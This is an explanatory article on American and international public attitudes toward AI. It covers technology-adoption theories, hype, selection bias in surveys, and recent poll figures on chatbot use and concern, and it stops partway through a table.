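# Public attitudes toward AI, and how hype and user experience shape its adoption

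## What do hype, experience and adoption mean, and how can their effects be told apart?

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are people's judgements about AI systems and their effects on people's lives, work and country. AI covers computer systems that do tasks that usually take human judgement, such as recognising speech, spotting fraud or writing text. Survey researchers measure these attitudes, while economists, psychologists and sociologists study why people do or don't adopt new tools. In the United States, use of AI is rising while opinion of it is falling, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

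Advertisements, news reports, employers, friends and a person's own experience of trying AI all affect what that person thinks of it and does with it. These influences usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

### The terms

Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available when they are made. An advertisement promising that an app will complete a household's tax return without mistakes is hype if nobody has tested the app on tax returns. Critics and journalists can also produce hype, for example in a newspaper column announcing that the same app will put every bookkeeper out of work by next year. A claim may have been hype even if it later comes true. AI-washing is a narrower term for a company presenting itself or its product as using AI more, or more effectively, than it does.

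Direct experience is what a person learns about AI by using a tool or being subject to one. A bookkeeper gains it by typing a question into an AI app, and a shopper gains it when their bank's fraud filter blocks a payment. Someone who only hears about these events does not gain direct experience.

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of AI, and it can concern a particular tool, AI's effect on the person, or AI's effect on society. The bookkeeper may like her app, expect AI to make her own week easier and still think it bad for the country. The difference between her last two ratings is the personal and societal gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that writers used perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The reviewers use "acceptance" only for willingness to use AI. One survey can therefore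 find low trust and another high acceptance among the same people, and both can be right.

Trial means having used a tool at least once, regular use means using it weekly or daily, and adoption means starting to use it regularly. A bookkeeper who opens the app one Sunday and forgets about it has only tried it, but she has adopted it once she drafts payment reminders with it every Friday. Organisations adopt tools too, and her firm might build the app into its month-end routine even though half the staff avoid it.

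### Why people take up a new tool, and why they drop it

The technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, is one of the best-known accounts of how people decide whether to use a new system. In this model, a person first forms two beliefs about the system. Perceived usefulness is how much they believe it would help with their tasks (Davis wrote of job performance), and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would be free of effort. They then weigh the expected benefit against the expected effort, form an intention, and use the system or do not.

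In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) tested how people's use of a program relates to how useful and how easy to use they think it is. He ran two studies with 152 users and four computer programs, measuring each belief with six questions. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much people said they used a program and 0.85 with how much they expected to use one in future, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. The correlations for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59. Davis's further analysis suggested that ease matters largely because an easy program seems more useful, and that people will put up with an awkward program if it does something they need.

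These numbers are less reliable because Davis's users reported both their beliefs and their use, and people like to give consistent answers. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, published later in *Management Science*, used a record of actual use of an email system instead of self-reports.

If hype makes people expect too much of a tool, Davis's model implies that more of them will try it, because their beliefs about the tool drive that decision even when those beliefs are wrong. If the tool then helps little, perceived usefulness should fall, and use should fall with it. But the model mainly explains why people start using a tool, and does not describe how they correct their beliefs afterward.

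Everett Rogers, an American sociologist, looked at whole populations in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He sorted people by when they adopt: innovators are the first 2.5 percent, early adopters the next 13.5 percent, then an early and a late majority of 34 percent each, and finally the "laggards". News and advertising make people aware of a new thing, but people who already use it do much of the persuading. A simple formula captures the result. If a share *p* of the population already uses a tool, the share that joins in the next period is roughly

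*r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *r* stands for the strength of word of mouth. Take *r* as 0.5. When 1 percent use the tool, about half a percentage point joins, because there are few users to spread the news. At 50 percent the gain is 12.5 points. At 95 percent it is down to about 2.4, because hardly anyone is left to persuade. Plotted over time, the total forms an S-shaped curve, which television sets and mobile phones roughly followed.

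Critics say Rogers's vocabulary is biased toward novelty, since "laggard" suggests that waiting is a failing. A person who waits may have judged the tool correctly. The formula implies that hype brings early adopters in sooner but can reduce adoption later. *r* depends on what those early adopters tell their friends, and if bold claims leave them disappointed, the curve can flatten at a lower level than a modest claim would have reached.

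Expectation confirmation theory, which the marketing scholar Richard Oliver set out in 1980, deals with disappointment. Buyers compare a product's performance with what they expected and adjust their opinion of it, which affects whether they buy again. A mediocre product can satisfy people who expected little of it. Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, applied the theory to software, arguing that first use and continued use need different explanations. Among the online banking users he surveyed, the intention to continue depended on satisfaction and on how useful they found the service after using it. Satisfaction depended on how far experience had confirmed their expectations. This could explain why people accept a system and later abandon it. The open-science group FORRT lists one replication of the paper, a 2016 study of mobile banking that supported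 all five of Bhattacherjee's hypotheses.

It seems to follow that hype must backfire, since higher expectations are easier to miss. The theory is less tidy than that. Expectations also pull satisfaction upward directly, because people partly see what they expect to see. In a simplified form,

satisfaction = *a* × expectation + *b* × (performance − expectation)

so that raising expectation by one point changes satisfaction by *a* − *b*. Say performance is 6 and hype lifts expectation from 5 to 8. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, satisfaction falls from 1.6 to 0.4. Swap the two weights and it rises from 3.2 to 4.4. Everything turns on which weight is larger. According to the Newcastle University guide *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, people may lean on their first expectations when a complex technology makes performance hard to judge, and bad surprises count for more than good ones. So hype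 should hurt most where failure is obvious, as when a navigation app sends a driver down a closed road. It may do less harm, or even help, where the user cannot easily check the result. The guide also lists weaknesses. Expectations shift as people learn, some employees report the expectations their managers want to hear, and people with no expectations at all may be content with very little.

The sociology of expectations deals with a different group, the researchers, firms, investors and governments who must commit money before a product exists. In the early 1990s Harro van Lente, one of its founders, studied engineers working on membranes for filtering liquids and gases, who kept asking what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding. When someone makes a broad promise, competitors fear missing out and move money and staff into the area. Researchers then turn the promise into specific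 targets, and everyone takes the activity as evidence that the field is real. One engineer even took van Lente's interest in the history of membranes as a sign that the technology deserved attention.

Borup, Brown and colleagues, including van Lente, introduced a collection of work in this tradition in their editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). Brown and Michael, in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), had already used old documents, interviews and focus groups to examine hopes for transplanting animal organs into people. They describe visions of the future as powerful in attracting resources but "highly unreliable" as forecasts. They also point out that people judge new promises partly by remembering earlier ones that failed.

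On this account, overblown expectations still attract money and people, and the money may help make part of the promise come true. Backers later leave if results lag, and Brown and Michael note cases in which failed expectations badly damaged the reputation of whole professions and industries. Ordinary users' satisfaction has little effect on this process, so investment can grow even when users are unimpressed.

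### The hype cycle and AI's earlier waves

A popular picture of rise and disappointment is the hype cycle, a chart that the analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995 at the research firm Gartner. The vertical axis shows expectations and the horizontal axis time. Gartner describes five phases:

- Innovation Trigger: a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists.
- Peak of Inflated Expectations: a few success stories circulate alongside many failures.
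- Trough of Disillusionment: trials fall short, interest drains away and some producers close.
- Slope of Enlightenment: firms work out what the technology is good for, and improved versions appear.
- Plateau of Productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

Gartner sells the charts to companies deciding whether to adopt a technology early, wait for a sound cost-benefit case, or hold off until others have proved it.

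The encyclopedia article *Gartner hype cycle* cites an analysis of Gartner's charts since 2000, which found that few technologies pass through an identifiable cycle. Most of the important technologies that people adopted in those years had not appeared on the charts early on. The writer David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, objects that the curve assumes a recovery. He notes that Bitcoin promoters treat each slump as the Trough and infer that the Slope must follow, although many technologies never recover. Borup and colleagues complained that the chart makes development look like a straight path, when people keep changing a technology as they use it. The phases are more useful for describing moods than for forecasting.

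AI does not fit a single cycle well because it has risen and slumped more than once. In 1965 the American researcher Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen well short of its promises, and the government cut support for university AI research. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. Past slumps are not enough to tell whether current claims about AI are exaggerated.

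### Why comparing users with non-users is not enough

Davis, Rogers and Oliver all give reasons to expect that use changes opinion. One way to check is to ask people how much they use AI and what they think of it. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asking 589 American adults to rate the acceptability of AI applications ranging from drafting emails to launching nuclear weapons. People with more experience of AI found the applications more acceptable overall, but the correlation was a modest 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation between people.

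If people who use AI view it more favorably than people who don't, using AI could have improved their opinion, or they could equally have approved of it already. A difference between users and non-users that existed before the use began is a selection effect, and it can be large enough to completely hide the effect of using AI.

The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 people. Of these, 500 are enthusiasts, who rate AI at 7 out of 10, and 500 are sceptics, who rate it at 4. In this example, using a tool lowers anyone's rating by half a point. The upper half of the table shows what happens when people choose for themselves whether to use the tool, and the lower half shows what happens when researchers decide by tossing a coin for each person.

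| Group | Enthusiasts | Sceptics | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to use the tool | 400 | 100 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Chose not to | 100 | 400 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Coin toss: tool | 250 | 250 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Coin toss: no tool | 250 | 250 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A survey taken afterwards in the self-chosen groups finds users 1.3 points more favourable than non-users, even though using the tool made every user less favourable. The 1.3 is the sum of a selection effect of +1.8 and a true effect of −0.5. A single survey cannot separate the two, so a newspaper might wrongly report that trying AI wins people over. Assigning people by coin toss removes the selection effect, because it spreads enthusiasts and sceptics evenly between the groups, along with age, income and traits that nobody thought to measure. The remaining gap of −0.5 therefore comes from the tool. Real coin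 tosses leave small chance imbalances, which shrink as the groups grow.

Surveys can partly isolate the effect of experience. Researchers can compare users with non-users of the same age and education, but the two groups may still differ in curiosity. They can also interview the same people twice and measure the change, but something else, such as a new job, may have altered both use and opinion in between. Eriksson and colleagues found that the link with experience also held for uses of AI by organisations (a median correlation of 0.21), where people may not have chosen the contact. This makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people who work in offices full of AI differ from those who do not.

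Experiments remain a minority of the evidence. Biały and colleagues found surveys in nearly 60 percent of the studies they reviewed and survey experiments in 12.4 percent. Many of those experiments vary what people hear about AI but not whether they use it. In an information experiment, researchers give randomly chosen people facts or claims about AI and compare them with people who received none, which isolates the effect of a message, including an exaggerated one. To tell the effects of hype and direct experience apart, researchers need to randomly assign each person to read an enthusiastic claim or not and, separately, to get the tool or not. Of the four resulting groups, the one that gets both the claim and the tool is the most informative. If its members end up less satisfied than people who got only the tool, Oliver's disappointment effect has outweighed the pull of high expectations.

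Random assignment has its own problems. Some people given a tool never open it, so researchers have to compare everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it. Dropping those who ignored it would reintroduce selection bias. Someone told to use a chatbot for two weeks may also react differently from someone who sought it out. Researchers also cannot randomise people's exposure to a year of national news.

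Randomly assigning participants to groups does not make them typical of a country. For that, researchers need a probability sample, which they recruit at random from the population. Eriksson and colleagues used an opt-in panel, which anyone may join, and matched it to the US population on sex, age and political affiliation. People who sign up for online surveys may still be more comfortable with software than other Americans.

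## How many people use AI, and what do they think of it?

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that reply to written or spoken requests, up from 33 percent in the summer of 2024. The figure comes from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. Pew recruits its survey panel at random from a Postal Service list of home addresses, so people cannot join by signing up.

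Twenty-four percent of adults used a chatbot every day, and 4 percent said they did so almost constantly. Another 25 percent used one several times a week or less. Pew's answer options do not separate people who use a chatbot every week from people who use one twice a year, so the share who use one at least weekly is between 24 and 49 percent.

Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, while the 2026 figure is the share who say they ever use them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would say yes to the older question but could reasonably say no to the newer one, so the change may hide some of the growth. Pew also asked an unchanged question about ChatGPT alone from 2023 to 2025, and the share who had used it rose from 18 to 34 percent. In 2026, when the question also listed other chatbots,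 ChatGPT reached 44 percent and Google's Gemini came second with 24 percent.

People mostly use chatbots to look things up (42 percent of all adults) and to do tasks at work (38 percent of those with a job). A fifth of adults ask them for medical advice, 10 percent use them for emotional support, and 4 percent use them for companionship.

Random recruitment does not mean that everyone takes part. The methodology in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) lists the losses at each stage. Twelve percent of the people Pew approached answered its recruitment survey, and 74 percent of those it then invited agreed to join the panel. Forty percent of those who agreed were still active in February 2026, and 87 percent of the members Pew contacted that month completed the survey. Multiplied together,

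0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87 ≈ 0.03

so about three in every hundred people ended up in the results. Pew corrects for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education, race, 2024 vote and how often people go online. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that Pew does not measure, such as curiosity about gadgets. The published margin of error of 1.6 points covers only the luck of the draw.

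### Why other surveys report higher figures

Other American surveys put AI use at 63, 65 or 72 percent. These figures can all be right, because "using AI" can mean having tried a chatbot once, opening one every week, or reading an AI-generated paragraph in search results. In Pew's February survey alone, the share of adults who use AI ranges from a quarter to about two thirds, depending on the definition.

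| What adults told Pew in February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Use a chatbot daily | 24% |
| Use ChatGPT | 44% |
| Use any chatbot | 49% |
| Read AI summaries at the top of search results | 60% |
| Interact with AI of any kind at least several times a week | about two thirds |

The higher figures depend partly on what people recognise as AI. When Pew asked which technology first comes to mind when people think of AI, they named chatbots most often, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Someone who thinks of robots probably doesn't count their bank's fraud filter as AI. Ten percent of adults were not sure whether they had ever read an AI summary in search results.

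AI search summaries also make it hard to separate people who use AI from people who are only exposed to it. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reported that 77 percent of adults see them at least sometimes. Seeing a summary does not mean a person chose to use AI, since the search company put it there. A survey that lists search engines among its AI tools will therefore report far more users than one that lists only chatbots.

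Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked about AI in general. Its *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports that 56 percent of Americans used AI weekly in early October 2026 and 22 percent never did, which leaves 78 percent who used it at least occasionally. The eight months between the Pew and Navigator surveys explain little of the difference, because Navigator's weekly figure was already about 49 percent in December 2025. At nearly the same time, Pew found about the same share using chatbots at any frequency.

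The way pollsters find people probably explains part of this. Navigator has usually recruited registered voters from an opt-in online panel and checked them against voter files. An online poll misses people who are offline, whereas Pew interviewed 189 members of its sample by telephone. If 5 percent of adults were offline and none of them used chatbots, leaving them out would raise Pew's 49 percent only to about 52. The larger risk is that people who join opt-in panels may be unusually comfortable with software.

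The best-supported figures for early 2026 are that half of American adults used chatbots and a quarter used them daily. Surveys that count AI search summaries, or anyone who has ever tried any AI tool, should produce much higher figures.

### Opinion fell in 2023, and some measures fell again in 2026

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The results below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026).

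| Feeling about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Mostly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the change in opinion happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became widely known. Concern rose by 14 points, while the middle group lost 10 points and the excited group 5. Opinion has hardly changed since then. Chatbot use grew from 33 to 49 percent between 2024 and 2026, while the share who were more concerned went from 51 to 52 percent. Although use has risen and opinion has worsened since 2021, opinion worsened most when few people had tried a chatbot, which is hard to explain if using chatbots made Americans dislike AI.

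Gallup's polling with Bentley University found a different pattern, in which opinion improved for two years and then lost nearly all of the gain in one. The survey asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in May 2026. The share answering more good than harm was 9 percent, the same as the excited share in Pew's survey.

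Pew ran another survey, of 5,273 adults, from 12 to 18 October 2026. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reported growing worry that AI is moving too fast and sharp rises in the shares who expect it to harm the environment and school education. This is compatible with the flat line in the table, because people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer to that question if their concern grew.

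Americans are less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. In Pew's February survey, 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. For themselves, 31 percent expected a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one. Nearly a fifth were unsure how AI would affect them, compared with 13 percent who were unsure about society.

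### Wording and the middle answer

Survey results can depend heavily on how pollsters word a question and which answers they allow. Max Roser, who founded the data publication Our World in Data, gathered five American surveys from 2026 to see how much this matters for AI in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). He included only surveys with probability samples. Quinnipiac University called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four pollsters used online panels that they or a contractor had recruited at random, mostly by post. Three of the surveys show how the available answers affect the results.

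| Poll | Sample | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% equally both | 9% more excited |
| Gallup and Bentley, May | 3,270 | 39% more harm than good | 52% equal harm and good | 9% more good |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | 55% more harm | not offered | 34% more good |

The other two surveys also found more negative views than positive ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults, and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. In the Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good.

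Quinnipiac's positive share is nearly four times as large as Gallup's. People with mild views can choose a middle answer when a poll offers one, and comparing the two polls gives a rough estimate of which way those people lean. Gallup found 39 percent for harm, 52 percent for equal amounts of harm and good, and 9 percent for good. To match Quinnipiac's 55 percent for harm and 34 percent for good, 16 of the 52 points in the middle would have to move to harm and 25 to good, leaving 11 with no answer either way. On this estimate, the people in the middle lean towards AI by 25 to 16, but not strongly enough to say so when they can avoid choosing.

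The estimate is crude because the two polls took place two months apart, one by telephone and one online, and their questions were not identical. But it suggests that the 9 percent Pew and Gallup both report measures enthusiasm, and that the share of Americans who think AI will do some good on balance is probably closer to a third. Even when Quinnipiac made respondents choose between good and harm, harm led by 21 points.

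Poll results can also depend on whether people are offered a "not sure" option. In February Pew asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and let people say they were not sure. Sixty-three percent chose too quickly, 19 percent the right pace, 2 percent too slowly and 16 percent not sure. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked a similar question in a September poll. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported the results as 64 percent too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow, leaving almost nobody undecided. The share answering "too fast" was nearly the same in both polls, but the other two answers together were 14 points higher than in Pew's survey, about the size of Pew's unsure group. It looks as if people without a firm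 view tend to choose one of those two answers when a poll doesn't offer "not sure", though the polls were also seven months apart and news in between may have affected the results.

Pew changed its main question after the first year. The 2021 version opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", giving speech and picture recognition as examples. Later surveys asked simply about artificial intelligence. Results on concern differed by only one point between 2021 and 2022, so the new wording probably had little effect, unless a real change in opinion offset it.

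Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac question about whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, and he concludes that 73 percent believe there is a risk. That is a fair reading as long as "risk" includes very small ones, since people can be somewhat concerned about an event they think very unlikely. Quinnipiac did not ask how likely they thought it was.

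### Polls that find an even split

Navigator's October survey is the main recent evidence against the claim that most Americans view AI unfavourably. It found 46 percent favourable and 45 percent unfavourable, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. Republicans were favourable by 54 to 39 percent, and men aged 55 and over by 52 to 40 percent.

Unlike the other pollsters, Navigator asked people for their opinion of AI itself, and a person can have a favourable one while expecting AI to eliminate jobs or spread lies. In the same survey, 68 percent liked the idea of getting useful information faster and 75 percent were worried about bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks, so many people must have held both views. Navigator's headline result also had no middle option like Pew's or Gallup's, so the mild optimists suggested by the Gallup and Quinnipiac numbers would mostly count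 as favourable.

Recruitment may also explain some of the difference between the polls. Roser left out opt-in panels because they can go badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew put the same question to its random panel. Some people who join panels for rewards click through without reading, and random clicking pushes the results of any two-way question towards an even split. If a tenth of a sample answered at random and the rest split 40 to 60, the poll would report 41 to 59. Careless answers would therefore explain only a small part of the gap between Navigator and Quinnipiac, and the difference in their questions is a better explanation for the rest.

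The speed of the change also calls for caution. Navigator's net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, rose 10 points in one month. With two random samples of 1,000 people, chance alone would produce a change of more than about 8 points roughly one time in twenty, so the rise may be real but is only slightly above that threshold. Among older men, net favourability rose 22 points, from −10 to +12. A sample of 1,000 would include perhaps 200 of them, which raises the threshold to about 19 points, and pollsters tend to highlight whichever group has moved most. Older men had been at +10 in December 2025, so their October result looks more like a return to normal after an unusual September than a change of opinion.

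Questions about particular uses also produced some favourable results. Thirty percent of all adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Because half of adults do not use chatbots and gave no answer, about six in ten users reported a benefit. Far fewer thought chatbots improved their happiness (8 percent) or relationships (6 percent).

For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found them generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks if a person checks the work. Translating for patients had the most support and deciding insurance claims the least. But 60% were uncomfortable with AI being part of tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Respondents were evenly split on whether AI would improve patients' health.

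### Age, sex, income and party

Pew's February tables set use and opinion side by side for the same people.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be good for society | Expect AI to be bad for society | Expect AI to be bad for them personally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% | 37% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 17% | 39% | 30% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 38% | 28% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% | 28% |
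| Men | 50% | 22% | 36% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 11% | 43% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% | 24% |
| Republicans and leaners | 49% | 19% | 37% | 29% |
| Democrats and leaners | 50% | 14% | 43% | 33% |

Adults under 30 and upper-income adults use chatbots at the same rate, 66 percent, but 48 percent of the younger group expect AI to harm society, compared with 33 percent of upper-income adults. Experience with chatbots does not lead everyone to the same opinion. People with higher incomes may expect to gain from AI as employers, shareholders or senior staff, while many people under 30 are looking for a first job, though the table cannot confirm that explanation.

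Young people are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, partly because fewer of them are unsure. Twenty-one percent of people aged 65 and over were not sure what AI would do to society, compared with 8 percent of those under 30. Among people who gave a definite answer, 52 percent of the young and 44 percent of the old expected harm, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. Views on the pace of AI hardly differ by age, with 61 to 65 percent of every age group telling Pew it was advancing too quickly.

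Young adults' turn against AI is clearer than their difference from other age groups at any one time. Gallup found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. The rise in the last year was the largest in any age group. Over the same year, the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with none rose from 29 to 41 percent. Pew's health survey found young adults more pessimistic than in 2022 about what AI will do for patients. Young adults were among the first to use AI tools widely, so unfamiliarity does not explain their pessimism.

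Men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, whereas in 2024 men were 11 points ahead. Men still use them more often, with 27 percent doing so daily compared with 20 percent of women. Women also remain more negative about AI. Thirty-five percent of men and 25 percent of women say chatbots help their productivity. Among women, 33 percent expect AI to affect them personally for the worse and 17 percent for the better, while men divide about evenly. Sixty-eight percent of women and 58 percent of men think AI is advancing too quickly.

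Asian adults view AI more favourably than any other group in Pew's survey. Seventy percent use chatbots, and 41 percent expect AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, while 20 percent expect a negative one. Pew interviewed them only in English, so the figures leave out Asian Americans who speak little English. The margin of error for this group is 5.6 points.

Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to use AI, and their opinions of it differ modestly. In June 2026, according to Roser's summary of Pew's data, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, while around one in ten in either party was more excited than concerned. The parties' trust in government has changed much more. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell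 from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so much of this change probably reflects feelings about who is in charge. The parties were also one point apart in 2024 on whether US companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more likely to doubt it.

### Which worries grew

In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025 and 75 percent before then. The increase was largest among people early or late in their careers. The share rose from 62 to 75 percent among adults under 30, and from 75 to 84 percent among workers aged 45 to 59. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to add jobs fell from 14 to 5 percent. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could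 picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten adults think the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as highly important, so the lower scores for innovation and China are more informative than the high ones.

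Worry about the pace of AI was at 63 percent in Pew's February survey and had grown again by October. Concern about AI's environmental impact is newer. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, use large amounts of electricity and water, and they became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections. A 2025 poll by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) found that 72 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact and 41 percent were at least very concerned. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* shows that Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry in the poll, with the smallest gap, 13 points, on AI. Concern was higher among college graduates (45 percent) than among people who had not finished high school (25 percent).

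Pew's October survey found that the shares expecting AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years had both risen sharply. Young adults accounted for much of the increase. Those under 30 are still studying or were recently in school, so their views on education may come from what they have seen around them, but few have direct experience of a data centre to inform their views on the environment.

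Americans are souring on AI even as their opinion of its abilities improves. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 how AI compares with people at particular tasks. The share who said it was worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does about as well as people, but respondents overall still rate AI below people on every task Gallup repeated. Fear of job losses rose over the same period. Higher opinions of what AI can do may add to the concern, because people who come to believe that a machine can drive or advise as well as a human have more reason to worry about drivers' and advisers' jobs.

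### Do countries that use AI more like it more?

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it, by telephone or in person in most of them. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. The United States and Italy had the highest share who were more concerned than excited, at 50 percent, and South Korea had the lowest, at 16 percent. No country had more than about three in ten people who said they were mainly excited.

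The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from late 2024 to early 2025. In emerging economies, 80 percent said they used AI regularly and 57 percent were willing to trust it. In advanced economies, 58 percent said they used it regularly and 39 percent were willing to trust it. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, using data from Ipsos, reported a similar gap. Eighty-three percent of respondents in China and 80 percent in Indonesia thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands.

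Across broad groups of countries, greater AI use goes with warmer opinion, but the size of the difference is less certain. Both surveys used online panels, which in poorer countries mostly reach well-educated city dwellers with decent incomes. Ipsos warns about this for several of the countries it covers. A sample of urban professionals in India will report more AI use than the country as a whole, and probably more enthusiasm. Pew avoids this problem by interviewing people face to face in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria, but many people there have heard little or nothing about AI, so low concern in those countries is partly a lack of any opinion.

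Records of actual use give a different ranking. Stanford's 2026 index cites Microsoft estimates, based on usage records from its own software and adjusted for each country's population and internet access, that put the United States 24th. About 28 percent of working-age Americans were using generative AI, which produces text or images, compared with about 61 percent in Singapore. Pew's American figure is higher, at 49 percent, because it counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot, while Microsoft counted people who used a product during a set period. The United States is low on both use and approval, which fits the general pattern of the two going together. France fits less well. Microsoft put its use at more than 40 percent, yet the French are regularly among the most sceptical people in Ipsos's surveys.

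Comparing countries also reveals little about how attitudes change within a country as use spreads. Singapore and the United States differ in government policy, economic growth and the tone of the press, and any of these could raise both use and approval. The Melbourne researchers had also surveyed 17 of the same countries in 2022, before ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, adoption rose, while people became less trusting of AI and more worried about it.

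## Does using AI, or hearing about it, change people's opinion of it?

Americans who use AI tend to have a better opinion of it than those who don't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two probability-sample surveys of US adults, one of 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and one of 1,320 in June and July. Respondents said how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month, and whether they expected its impact on the United States over the next ten years to be positive or negative.

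| Use of AI in the past month | Positive, Feb–Mar | Negative, Feb–Mar | Positive, Jun–Jul | Negative, Jun–Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11% | 46% | 9% | 54% |
| Between once and a few times | 15% | 47% | 14% | 40% |
| Many times or almost every day | 23% | 34% | 29% | 29% |

Everyone else expected equal amounts of good and bad or was not sure. In the summer survey, six times as many non-users expected a negative impact as a positive one, while frequent users were evenly split between the two.

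Some or all of this difference could be a selection effect, because people who dislike AI have less reason to use it. The two surveys show some sign of this, as non-users became more negative between them and frequent users less so, yet the share of all adults who expected a negative impact barely moved, from 42 to 39 percent. Nearly everyone in the second survey had also answered the first. Some had stopped using AI in between, and the share who never used it rose from 16 to 21 percent. When people who dislike AI stop using it, the average opinion among both users and non-users changes even though nobody has changed their mind. If four of ten frequent users are negative and two of those four stop, the negative share among the remaining eight falls from 40 to 25 percent. With only 195 non-users in the first survey and 253 in the second, chance could also explain much of the shift.

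Frequent users are not more optimistic about everything. The table below gives the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative impact on each of five areas of life. The medical figures come from the first survey and the rest from the second.

| Expect a negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Frequent users |
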